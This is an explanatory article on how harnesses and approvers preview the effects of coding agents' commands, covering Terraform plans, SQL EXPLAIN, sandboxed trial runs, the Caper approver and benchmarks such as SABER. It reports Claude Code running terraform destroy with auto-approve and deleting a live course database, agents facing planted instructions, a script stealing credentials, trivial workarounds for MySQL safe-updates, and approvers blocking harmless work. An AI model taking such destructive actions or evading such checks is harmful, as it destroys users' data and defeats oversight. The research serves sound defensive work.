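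The most dangerous gap is probably in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. Its `-WhatIf` option makes a supporting command print what it would do instead of doing it. A script can accept the option and pass it on to PowerShell's own commands, but other programs the script starts will run normally unless its author has prevented this. If a script deletes a folder with `Remove-Item` and then runs `git push --force`, running it with `-WhatIf` would leave the folder in place but still carry out the push. It would therefore be a serious mistake for a harness to treat every command containing `-WhatIf` as harmless.

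### How an agent destroyed a course platform

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code ran a Terraform command that deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). He was adding a second website to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

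Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When the agent ran `terraform plan`, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create all of it again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan listed a hundred objects when he expected five or six. He saw at once from the number that something was wrong, but he had switched off permission checks, so the agent was already applying the plan without waiting for his response. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates.

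Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it did so, he copied an archive from his old computer to the new one. It contained the real state file, which described the live platform. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with this one, but Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a "cleaner and simpler" way to finish than deleting objects one by one, and he let it go ahead.

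Before the agent unpacked the archive, `terraform destroy` would have deleted the duplicates in the new state file. Unpacking the archive restored the correct state file, so the same command then deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake explains only why the duplicates existed.

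`terraform destroy` normally lists everything it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the agent used auto-approve, so Terraform didn't wait. He had accepted the agent's explanation that Terraform should remove what it had created. Neither account mentions him reading a list of what would be deleted.

A saved destroy plan, made after the state file changed, would have listed the course database by name. Grigorev teaches Terraform and would have understood the entry, though he was only half watching and might not have read that far. He might also have approved the plan believing he could restore the data from the automatic backups. He didn't know that these would be deleted with the database, and he wouldn't necessarily have learned this from a list of objects to destroy. AWS found a copy of the database and restored it 24 hours after the deletion,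 including a table with 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan, runs destructive actions himself, and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, which blocks an accidental deletion even if nobody reads the plan. But he points out that anyone with enough access can still turn the protection off from the command line.

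## What does SQL EXPLAIN tell the person who approves a query?

The database command EXPLAIN, like `terraform plan`, prints a plan before anything runs. A Terraform plan lists what will change, but EXPLAIN was built to show how the database will carry out a statement, so it leaves out most of what an approver needs to know about the effects.

A relational database keeps its data in tables, with one row for each item, such as a customer or an order. People and programs use a language called SQL to read rows (`SELECT`), change them (`UPDATE`) or remove them (`DELETE`). A SQL statement describes the result, and the database chooses the steps. To find the customers in Leeds, for example, the database could read the whole table or look up "Leeds" in an index, which works like the index of a book. A component called the planner estimates how much work each method would take and picks the one with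 the lowest estimate. EXPLAIN prints the method the planner picked.

PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* points out that every correct plan for a query should produce the same rows. Plans differ in speed, so EXPLAIN is useful to a developer who wants to know why a query is slow. An approver wants to know the query's effects, which don't depend on the plan.

### What the numbers mean

For a query that reads a whole table of 10,000 rows, PostgreSQL's documentation shows this plan:

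```
Seq Scan on tenk1  (cost=0.00..445.00 rows=10000 width=244)
```

"Seq Scan" means that the database will read the table from start to finish. The two costs are estimates for the work before the first row comes out and for the whole step. `rows` is the estimated number of rows the step will pass on, and `width` is their average size in bytes. The cost has no natural unit. By default, PostgreSQL counts 1 for each page it reads from disk and 0.01 for each row it processes, and this table has 345 pages:

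345 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 445

If the query has a condition that only 7,000 rows meet, the cost rises to 470, because the database still reads every row and also has to check each one. The estimate also excludes the work of changing or deleting rows. Deleting an entire table can therefore have a lower estimated cost than deleting part of it, and an approver who took the cost as a measure of danger would think the partial deletion was more dangerous.

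### A deletion that also removes orders

Suppose an online shop once imported some customers from an older system, and the owner asks an agent to delete the imported accounts that nobody uses. The agent proposes this statement:

```
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE source = 'import' AND last_login IS NULL;
```

Most of the imported customers order by phone and have never needed to log in, so an account with no logins may still be in use. The table of orders has a foreign key, a rule that ties each order to a row in the customer table. The shop's developer set it to `ON DELETE CASCADE`, so deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. In this illustration, the shop has 100,000 customers, the statement matches 1,900 of them, and those 1,900 have placed 7,400 orders.

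EXPLAIN might print the following (again with illustrative figures):

```
 Delete on customers  (cost=0.00..2450.00 rows=0 width=0)
   ->  Seq Scan on customers  (cost=0.00..2450.00 rows=60 width=6)
         Filter: ((last_login IS NULL) AND (source = 'import'::text))
```

The 60 in the second line is the estimated number of customers the query will delete. The first line has `rows=0` because a deletion normally returns no rows to whoever ran it, but an approver in a hurry could read it as "deletes nothing". The plan doesn't mention orders.

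The approver, or the harness, could also count the matching customers by running `SELECT count(*)` with the same condition. This query changes no data and returns the true figure of 1,900, but it doesn't reveal the orders either. Someone who knew about the foreign key could write another query to count them. However, the rule is in the definition of the orders table, which the `DELETE` statement doesn't mention.

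| What the approver looks at | Customers | Orders | Does it delete anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | No number | Not mentioned | No |
| EXPLAIN | About 60 | Not mentioned | No |
| A count with the same condition | 1,900 | Not mentioned | No |
| EXPLAIN ANALYZE | 1,900 | A trigger ran 1,900 times | Yes |
| A trial run, then rollback | 1,900 | 7,400, if someone counts them | Only until the rollback |

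An approver can still use EXPLAIN to catch a large mistake. If the agent had left out the condition, the estimate would be 100,000, and if it had written `OR` instead of `AND`, the estimate would be nearly 5,000. When a table consists of several smaller ones, EXPLAIN also lists those a deletion would touch.

### EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement

Adding the word `ANALYZE` makes PostgreSQL execute the statement and print the true row counts next to the estimates. An approver who doubts the figure of 60 might well ask for this. It is usually harmless for a `SELECT`, but for the shop's `DELETE` it would delete the customers before printing the correct number. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that the statement's side effects happen as usual. A harness that treats every command beginning with `EXPLAIN` as read-only and lets it through would therefore let an agent delete the rows of any table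 it has permission to change.

Even after the deletion, the output shows little about the orders. PostgreSQL carries out a cascade with a trigger, and EXPLAIN ANALYZE reports how long each trigger took and how often it ran. In a sample that a user posted in *Plans for ON DELETE CASCADE?*, deleting one parent row produces a line with the trigger's time and `calls=1`, but no count of the related rows. The shop's trigger would run once for each deleted customer, so the output would show 1,900 calls whether those customers had placed no orders or a million. Triggers that the database defers to the end of the transaction don't appear.

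An add-on called auto_explain gives more detail and can log the statements that run inside a trigger. Klaver explained on PostgreSQL's mailing list that it has to be installed separately. The person asking had already concluded that they probably couldn't get it. An approver who doesn't run the database server may not be able to get it either.

Plain EXPLAIN doesn't show triggers, and PostgreSQL couldn't always predict what they do. David Gould pointed out in *Incomplete Explain for delete* (2015) that a trigger can build its SQL as it runs, so the query doesn't exist beforehand. A simple cascade is more predictable, and EXPLAIN could in principle include it. *Incomplete Explain for delete* began with a user asking for a similar addition after one deletion took more than 12 hours and another took 6 seconds. The plan had left out the checks on other tables that referred to the deleted rows.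 EXPLAIN can therefore also fail to show an approver how long a statement will keep a database busy.

Other databases have similar gaps. Cockroach Labs' *Foreign Key Constraint* advises caution with cascades in CockroachDB because they don't list what they delete or update.

### How wrong the row estimates can be

The planner's estimate of 60 customers follows from a simple assumption. PostgreSQL keeps statistics on each column, which it gathers from a random sample of the table. Suppose they show that 2% of the shop's customers came from the import and 3% have never logged in. By default, PostgreSQL treats the two conditions as independent and multiplies:

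100,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 60

But the conditions are closely related. Of the 2,000 imported customers, 1,900 have never logged in, so the actual number is about 32 times the estimate.

In 2015, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, measured such errors in PostgreSQL and four other database systems. They loaded a real database of films and actors, wrote 113 queries that a film enthusiast might ask, and compared the estimates with the true counts. Their measure, the q-error, is the factor by which an estimate is wrong in either direction:

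q = max(estimate / true count, true count / estimate)

PostgreSQL's median q-error for 629 single-table selections was 1.00, where 1 is a perfect estimate. But one estimate in twenty was wrong by a factor of 6.1 or more, and the worst was wrong by a factor of 207. In the other systems, the worst errors ranged from a factor of 43 to a factor of 104,000.

Estimates get much worse when a query combines tables, which SQL calls a join. PostgreSQL's estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more in 16% of cases with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three. The most accurate of the five systems did only somewhat better, at 15%, 25% and 36%. All five tended to underestimate as the number of joins grew. Underestimates are more dangerous for an approver because they make a large change look small.

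Ten years later, *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) returned to the question. By then, researchers had trained machine-learning models that often estimated more accurately on benchmarks, but few database companies had adopted them, partly because they took a lot of computing power to run and were hard to predict. The paper also reports that on SQLStorm, a newer and larger set of queries, the databases' own estimates tended to be too high rather than too low, so an approver can't correct for the error by assuming that the true number is larger.

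All of these queries read data. Many deletions involve only one table and one condition, and PostgreSQL's estimate for those is probably close. An agent's cleanup is more likely to combine conditions or refer to other tables ("customers with no order since 2020"), and then the estimate is a weak basis for approval. The planner may choose the same plan for 60 rows as for 1,900, but an approver would often decide differently. An exact count usually takes only one more query.

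### Deleting the rows and putting them back

Most databases can group statements into a transaction, whose changes become permanent only when someone commits it. Until then, `ROLLBACK` undoes them. The harness can use this to run the shop's deletion and see what happens:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;     -- 52,000
DELETE FROM customers
  WHERE source = 'import' AND last_login IS NULL;   -- 1,900 rows
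SELECT count(*) FROM orders;     -- 44,600
ROLLBACK;
```

The difference between the two counts is the 7,400 lost orders, provided no new orders arrive in between. This loss is observed rather than predicted, and it includes the effects of cascades and ordinary triggers. Someone still has to think of counting the orders, but PostgreSQL tracks how many rows each transaction has deleted from every table, so a harness can check those numbers without guessing which tables to count.

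The trial can block other users while its transaction is open. PostgreSQL locks each row it deletes and normally holds the lock until the transaction ends, so anyone else who tries to change those customers has to wait. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, and `DROP TABLE`, which removes it, block even people who only want to read the table. If the harness kept the transaction open during a long wait for approval, part of the shop could stop working.

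The harness could instead roll back at once and run the statement again after approval. But the second run might delete different rows, since someone may have imported another 40 phone customers in the meantime. As a compromise, the harness could repeat the counts during the second run and commit only if they match what the approver saw. Deleting a fixed list of customer numbers would be stricter, although those customers could still place new orders before the deletion.

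Some effects survive a rollback. PostgreSQL numbers new rows with counters called sequences, and according to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, it doesn't take back the numbers used by a transaction that is rolled back. A trial that inserts 500 orders therefore leaves a gap of 500 in the order numbers. The gap is usually harmless, but resetting a sequence with `setval` may cause harm. The reset affects other users immediately and a rollback doesn't undo it, so the shop's next order could get a number that is already in use. The agent would write the reset as `SELECT setval(...)`, so a rule that treats every `SELECT` as read-only would miss it.

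A rollback also can't undo anything outside the database. If a trigger emails customers that their account has been closed, the trial would send 1,900 emails. The trial may also skip checks that the database defers until the transaction commits, so the real run could fail even though the trial succeeded. PostgreSQL users can avoid this by telling the database to run these checks immediately.

In MySQL, another widely used database, some statements can't be tried this way. MySQL commits automatically when it runs statements such as `TRUNCATE TABLE`, `DROP TABLE` and `ALTER TABLE`, which also makes every earlier change in the transaction permanent. If an agent's script deleted the customers and then emptied the orders table with `TRUNCATE TABLE`, a `ROLLBACK` at the end would restore neither. PostgreSQL can roll back both statements. In either system, a script that contains its own `COMMIT`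 would make changes permanent during the trial, so the harness has to check for one first.

A trial `DELETE` inside a MySQL transaction can permanently delete rows if the connection drops. By default, the standard `mysql` program reconnects once and resends the interrupted statement. According to MySQL's documentation, the old transaction and the session's settings are lost by then. The `DELETE` could therefore run outside any transaction and take effect immediately. The `--skip-reconnect` option prevents this.

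### Guards that don't depend on the approver

MySQL has a safe-updates mode that rejects an `UPDATE` or `DELETE` unless it selects rows by an indexed key or limits how many it affects. This prevents accidents where someone forgets the `WHERE` clause. It would also reject the shop's deletion if neither `source` nor `last_login` had an index.

The mode is easy to satisfy without making a statement safer. Bytebase's *ERROR 1175* suggests adding `WHERE customer_id > 0` to an update and labels this as safe, although the condition normally matches every customer. It also shows how to switch the mode off. An agent that hits the error could easily find and apply either fix.

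The foreign key would have protected the shop better if the developer had chosen `RESTRICT` instead of `CASCADE`, because the database would have refused to delete any customer with orders. The agent would have received an error naming the orders table, and the owner might have learned about the phone customers before losing them.

### Whether people can spot a wrong query

Several studies have asked people to check SQL that a language model wrote. The queries only read data, so a mistake led to a wrong answer and destroyed nothing.

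In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) had 20 people who knew SQL answer 12 questions each. Ten wrote their queries by hand, and ten used a commercial tool that generated queries with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and let them edit the result. The people with the tool took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 percentage points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran without an error and returned a plausible table. Participants' positive remarks during a task didn't reliably predict a correct answer, so an approver's confidence may be poor evidence that a query is right.

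People often check a query by running it. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), 13 of 16 participants went through the SQL clause by clause, and 13 ran it to look for errors and see whether the output seemed right. An approver can't safely test a `DELETE` by running it, but they can run a `SELECT` with the same condition to see the rows the `DELETE` would remove.

It is less clear whether explanations or sample results help more. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment by Ning and colleagues in which people repaired faulty queries with a step-by-step view, a diagram or a chatbot. None of these made people significantly faster or more accurate than editing the SQL directly. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), most participants found a step-by-step view effective for locating the faulty part of a query, but half of them thought it was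 no use for repairing the query. One expert called the view redundant because most errors were visible at first glance. An approver can refuse a statement without repairing it, so an aid that only helps to locate errors may still be useful.

Other tools had better results. *SQLucid* (2024) presents a tool that explains each step of a query in plain language and lets the user edit it. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that participants in a study of 30 people completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid and 67% with DIY, a tool that shows the result of each step on a small sample database. This study comes closest to comparing explanations with sample results, but the tools also differed in other ways. *QueryGenie* (2025) reports a smaller test, with 65 correct answers out of 72 for a system that shows its intermediate steps and 48 out of 72 for another tool that used the same model. People took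 longer with QueryGenie, often because they were reading the steps.

For the shop's deletion, sample rows would probably help more than an explanation. "Deletes imported customers who have never logged in" correctly describes the condition, and the owner would probably approve it. A sample of ten of these customers, with the date of each one's last order, would show the owner that people still use these accounts.

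A sample works less well when only a few of the rows are wrong. If a share w of the matching rows should stay, a random sample of n rows contains at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

When half the rows are wrong, a sample of ten has a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. When 1% are wrong, which here would be 19 customers, the chance is only about 10%. The harness could improve the odds by listing the customers with the most recent orders first, but that requires knowing that the owner would care about recent orders.

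## Is a predicted effect as good as an observed one?

`terraform plan` and `EXPLAIN` each preview the work of a single tool. For an arbitrary command, such as `make clean` or `python3 setup.py`, a harness can get a preview in two ways. It can have a language model read the command and any code the model can find, then predict the effects. This doesn't require running anything, but the prediction can be wrong. Or the harness can run the command in an isolated copy of the files and report what changed. That report records what happened, but only includes effects that the copy can contain.

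### Dry runs for any command

Programmers built tools of the second kind before coding agents existed. One, `maybe`, runs a command but intercepts its changes to files. Kitt (2016), in *maybe(1)*, explains that the command receives a success signal for each change, although nothing has changed. Afterwards, `maybe` lists the attempted changes and lets the user run the command again without interception. The preview can go wrong partway through, because a script that creates a folder and then looks inside it would find no folder. The real run can also differ from the preview.

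Mbox, a tool from MIT CSAIL, puts a separate layer on top of the real files. The program sees its own changes, but the real files don't change unless the user copies selected changes across afterwards. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe a newer tool, `try`, that works similarly for Linux commands. For example, `find . -name '*tmp*' -delete` deletes everything whose name contains "tmp", and `find` has no dry run of its own. With `try -n` in front, the command runs against a private view of the user's files, and the output lists what it deleted there, including a folder called `tmp_build` and a log file. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` for everyday accidents and don't claim that it can confine malicious code.

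ShellVis, the tool in which Horowitz and Heer tested their buggy deletion script, borrows this method and shows the effects of each line separately. All seven participants found the sandbox helpful, and several said it made them feel confident or comfortable. That confidence was slightly too high, because some commands run in the prototype can still alter the original files.

These tools show the effects to a person. Wu, Chen and colleagues released Caper in October 2026. It instead gives the effects to a second language model, which decides whether the agent may keep the result.

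### How Caper handles a command

The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. When it proposes a shell command, Caper does the following:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and a time limit, and traces the requests that the command makes to the operating system. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It condenses the trace into a short effects report.
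4. A model approver reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and answers "allow" or "block" with a reason.
5. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something else.

The third step matters because a raw trace is mostly noise. In one set of tests, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. The report lists lasting file changes (with a diff for small text files), attempted connections, output, and reads of sensitive files such as stored passwords. It also records which files a process read before producing output or trying to connect, and how much of the trace the report covers.

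In one recorded case, the agent ran a project script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests it checks dependencies. The report showed the script had read a file of credentials and then tried to connect to outside addresses. The approver blocked it because a dependency check needs neither.

An allowed command runs only once. The approver judges a result that already exists, and Caper keeps that result, so no later run can turn out differently. This is a stronger binding than a guarantee that the command's text will stay the same.

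The copy also added little delay in these tests, about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without a report. The test projects were small, though, and a twenty-minute test suite would have to finish before the approver could decide.

### Tasks where the danger lies in the project

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), consists of 716 small projects, each with a reasonable request for an agent. Some projects contain instructions planted by an attacker. Others offer the agent a needlessly risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the rest, a note or setting shows that the request itself is dangerous, for instance because the database is the live one. Hu and colleagues judge what the agent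 did and what changed, so refusing after the damage is done doesn't count as safe. Even the best of the 13 models they tested caused harm in more than 54% of tasks.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested approvers on the 682 tasks that need only shell commands, using a newer agent model and a corrected scoring program. Without an approver, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm. The rate was between 14.8% and 18.8% with five existing approvers that decide from text, and 6.7% with Caper. The text approvers cut the harm rate by at most about a quarter, and Caper cut it by about two thirds. Under the original scoring, which counted some harmless commands as harmful, the rate was 9.0% with Caper and 16.0% with the best text approver.

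Claude Code's auto mode was the only text approver that ran inside Claude Code, so the fairest comparison keeps Claude Code, the agent model and the approver model the same and replaces only auto mode's way of deciding with Caper's. That change lowered harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Caper was also strict, blocking 23.7% of the commands the agent proposed. The share of tasks the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% without an approver to 48.6% with Caper. In many of the remaining tasks, the agent declined or stopped to consult the user, which is often the right response in SABER. But SABER has no harmless version of each task, so its results don't show how many blocks were mistakes.

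Wu, Chen and colleagues designed the second set of tasks to measure this. They took 13 projects from the study by Zhong and colleagues and made 102 pairs of tasks from them. Both tasks in a pair have the same request, such as deploying a website to a test folder, and the same command, which runs a tool that does what the user asked. In the harmful task, but not the harmless one, the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the request never mentioned. As with the two Makefiles, an approver who sees only the text can't do better than chance at telling which task is harmful.

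An approver with complete information can get every pair right. Wu, Chen and colleagues gave two models the tool's full code and all the file changes, and both models judged all 204 tasks correctly in each of three attempts. Mistakes by other approvers on these tasks must therefore come from missing information or from misusing the information they have.

### What predictions and observations added

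With the five text approvers, between 62.7% and 94.1% of the harmful tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approver. Wu, Chen and colleagues then kept their own approver model and changed only what it saw:

| What the approver saw | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
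| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, but without diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Harm occurred in 4 of 102 tasks when the approver saw predicted effects and in 8 when it saw observed ones. That difference is small and each task ran only once, so it could easily be chance. The approver wrongly blocked 63 harmless twins when it saw predicted effects, compared with 1 when it saw observed ones.

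The diffs helped with overwritten files. Without them, ten of the overwriting tasks ended in harm instead of three, while the number for deletions hardly changed. A deletion is obvious from a list of files, but an overwrite shows up only as a change in file size. In one deployment task, the tool shrank `app.js` from 29 bytes to 11, and the diff showed that a comment had replaced the code. The approver blocked the tool, and the agent then copied the website's files to the test folder without it.

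### Why prediction didn't clear the harmless commands

The predicting model had a fair chance to work out the effect, because before the command ran it could read the working directory and follow references through up to 16 files. For 78 of the harmless twins, it could read the tool's code this way, and the approver still blocked 39 of them. For the other 24, the tool was a compiled program that the model couldn't read, and the approver blocked them all.

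An approver needs only one credible sign of harm to block a harmful command, and a prediction can supply that, but allowing a harmless command takes some assurance that nothing else will happen. A prediction lists what a model expects, and the approver can't tell whether the model overlooked something. Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute the false blocks to this uncertainty. An observed report compares the workspace before and after the run, so if `app.js` isn't among the changes, the approver has good reason to believe that the tool didn't change it.

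With the compiled programs, prediction led to no harm, but only because the approver refused harmful and harmless programs alike. Strictness therefore explains some of prediction's low harm rate, but not all of it. Without the predictions, the approver blocked just as many harmless twins and still let through more than four times as much harm.

The ratio r is the approval rate for harmful commands divided by the rate for harmless ones. If we use the share of tasks that ended in harm as a rough estimate of the approval rate for harmful commands, r is about 0.10 (0.039/0.382) with predictions and about 0.08 (0.078/0.990) with observations. An approval is thus about equally good evidence of safety in both cases, but a block is much stronger evidence of danger with observations. With observed effects, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of harmful tasks and blocked only 1.0% of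 the harmless twins. With predictions, it blocked 61.8% of the twins, so even if it had stopped every harmful command, a block would have been only 1.6 times as likely for a harmful command as for a harmless one.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 commands are harmful, as in the earlier example. At these rates, an approver with predictions would block about 6,100 harmless commands, while an approver with observations would block about 100. Real sessions would produce fewer false blocks, since most commands don't run an unfamiliar tool. But a developer would probably switch off a harness that blocked even 610 harmless commands in 10,000.

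A better model might predict the effects of readable code confidently enough to clear more of it. It still couldn't predict the effects of a program it can't read, or effects that depend on a database it hasn't seen.

### A model made these decisions

The approver in all of these tests was a language model, so the results show what information the effects report contains, but not how people would use it. A person may skim a report just as they skim a command. They may also have information about the project that the model lacks.

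Even when the approver was a model, the benefit depended on which model it was. When Wu, Chen and colleagues used a weaker model, showing it observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of harmful tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model apparently became more likely to allow commands in general, including some whose damage was in the report.

The paired tasks also suit Caper particularly well. All the damage is to local files, which Caper's report records best, and the people who built Caper also built the test. The gap in false blocks is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but it may be smaller for other kinds of harm.

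### Agents that receive forecasts

Another test of prediction had less encouraging results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive forecasts of their own actions' consequences. The agents did office-style digital tasks in one simulated environment and household robot tasks in another. Some agents had no forecasts, while others could request one and were free to ignore it. In the strictest version, a forecast of harm blocked the action and the agent had to propose another.

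For the digital tasks, the safety score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the agent followed rules about tools, data and information sharing. For the household tasks, the table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent model | Digital, no forecast | Digital, optional | Digital, enforced | Household, no forecast | Household, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
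| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Enforced forecasts raised the safety scores of all four models on the digital tasks, but of only one model on the household tasks. With enforced forecasts, the models also used 6.31 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on digital tasks and 3.15 times as many on household tasks. Two of the models completed noticeably less of their digital work. Optional forecasts made little consistent difference, partly because the agents seldom requested them, and GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one on the household tasks.

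Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately on recorded sessions. Several models were much worse at catching risks when the risks were more than one action ahead. Their overall accuracy could stay high even if they missed many of the dangerous actions, because most actions were safe.

The researchers then altered the forecasts to test whether their content mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered the task completion score by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts produced a safety score of 90.1, higher than with genuine forecasts, but a completion score of 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. A safety score alone can therefore make an approver that blocks useful work look like one that foresees harm, much as the harm rate alone made prediction look better than it was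 in the tests of Caper.

One result seems to contradict Caper's. Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a sandbox and gave the agent the observed result, but this worked no better than ordinary enforced forecasts. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion with observed results, compared with 85.1 and 82.4 with forecasts. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Whether an action breaks a rule about who may receive a document is often clear from the action itself, so running it adds little. Wu, Chen and colleagues instead chose commands whose harm can't be seen in their text. The sandbox also checked only one action at a time, and agents broke rules later in the session.

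### Exploring several futures

In *From Control to Foresight* (March 2026), He and Lim propose letting users explore several simulated futures before committing to any of them, instead of showing only the effects of one action. They point out that an agent may consider many options but presents only the one it chooses, so the user has to imagine the rest.

In the paper's example, an agent planning a trip across several cities proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The simulation shows a 30% risk of a delay, a later flight that avoids this risk for $50 more, and another airport that would open up further options. A user who saw only the first flight might have approved it without knowing there were trade-offs to consider.

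He and Lim illustrate their argument with an imagined scenario and report no experiment. The 30% is part of that scenario, and nobody has tested whether people choose better flights this way. They acknowledge that a model's simulations may invent outcomes, leave out important dependencies or be too optimistic, and that comparing many futures takes effort. Zhao and colleagues' results on longer forecasts make the first worry more serious. Still, an agent can't book a flight in a copy of the airline and watch what happens to the connection, so a prediction may be the only preview available for decisions like this one.

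### Running first and undoing later

Some systems run the command first and let the user judge the result afterwards. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it. Their design therefore lets the user undo an action after it has run. For files it relies on saved versions, and for databases it can hold a transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change.

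For services without such a mechanism, GoEX can have a model write an action that reverses the first, such as deleting a Slack message the agent posted. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this reversal is not guaranteed to work. Developers can instead supply reversals that they have checked. Even a correct reversal may come too late if a colleague has already read the message. For actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the damage in advance by restricting which accounts the agent can use. The paper describes a design and doesn't test whether people make better decisions with it.

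YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' file system, keeps all the agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS stops the command at that point and asks the user about the particular file. A developer who would have approved a routine-looking build command may well hesitate when asked whether it can read their private login key.

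Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had destructive side effects. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a test folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The user could still have rejected the changes, because none had reached the real files. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it.

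Wu, Chen and colleagues tried the same approach on their 102 harmful tasks, with a different agent model and their own version of what YoloFS shows the agent. Harm occurred in 3 of the 66 tasks where the agent reversed something and in 33 of the 36 where it reversed nothing. In total, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper. They conclude that someone other than the agent that proposed the command should judge the changes before they become final.

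Their comparison is a little unfair to YoloFS, because they counted the state the agent would have handed to the user and left out the user's review. The 35.3% is better read as the share of cases the user would still have had to catch. Their version also never blocked anything, whereas the real YoloFS prompts the user before a command reads sensitive files. But a review at the end of a session can cover the effects of hundreds of commands, and the user could easily miss one deleted file.

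### What a copy can't settle

A copy can't contain effects on other people's computers. Suppose an agent proposes `python3 refund.py`, which instructs a payment company to refund customers. With the network off, the report would list a failed connection to that company. The script might fail before sending the request, so the approver wouldn't learn whether it was for £5 or £5,000.

Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest routing such traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder. The approver could then see the amount, but everything the script did afterwards would depend on an invented reply. Horowitz and Heer propose stopping at the request, showing it to the user, and letting them allow it or type in the reply they expect. They haven't tested this, and they note that there is no general way to simulate how an unknown server will respond. Downloads are easier to handle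 because the files are saved in the copy and deleted with it. But a request that only fetches data may still cost money if the service charges per request.

Undoing external effects requires a separate remedy for each. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) borrows a database method that pairs every step with an action that compensates for it. An agent can compensate for a booking by cancelling it, but it can't unsend an email. Agents that work at the same time make this harder. If one agent changes a price and another sends invoices, restoring the old price leaves the invoices wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms that undo external effects in even fewer.

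An observation also describes only one run. A script that deletes old log files might remove three today and three hundred after a busy month, so one preview is weak grounds for choosing "don't ask again". Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would resist one.

As with a Terraform plan, the real state may change while the approver is deciding. If a colleague edits the same files, applying the result from the copy could overwrite their work, so the harness would first have to check for such edits and prepare a new preview if it found any. The agent also has to wait for the decision, unless it keeps working in the copy and leaves the user more to review later.

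Even a complete list of effects doesn't show whether the user wants them. The paired tasks hardly test this, because their harmful effects are ones almost no user would want, such as a deployment that replaces source code with a comment. The approver did slightly better on these tasks when it saw only the command and the observed effects, without the user's request. SABER tests this problem more. On its tasks about leaked information, 4.3% ended in harm with Caper and 18.5% with auto mode. On its tasks about destroyed data, the figures were 14.3% and 13.0%. Perhaps it is often clear that a command will destroy data, and the hard part is knowing whether the data still matters. Running the online shop's deletion in a copy would show that 7,400 orders disappear, but not that the owner still needs them.

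## Do people decide better when they are shown consequences?

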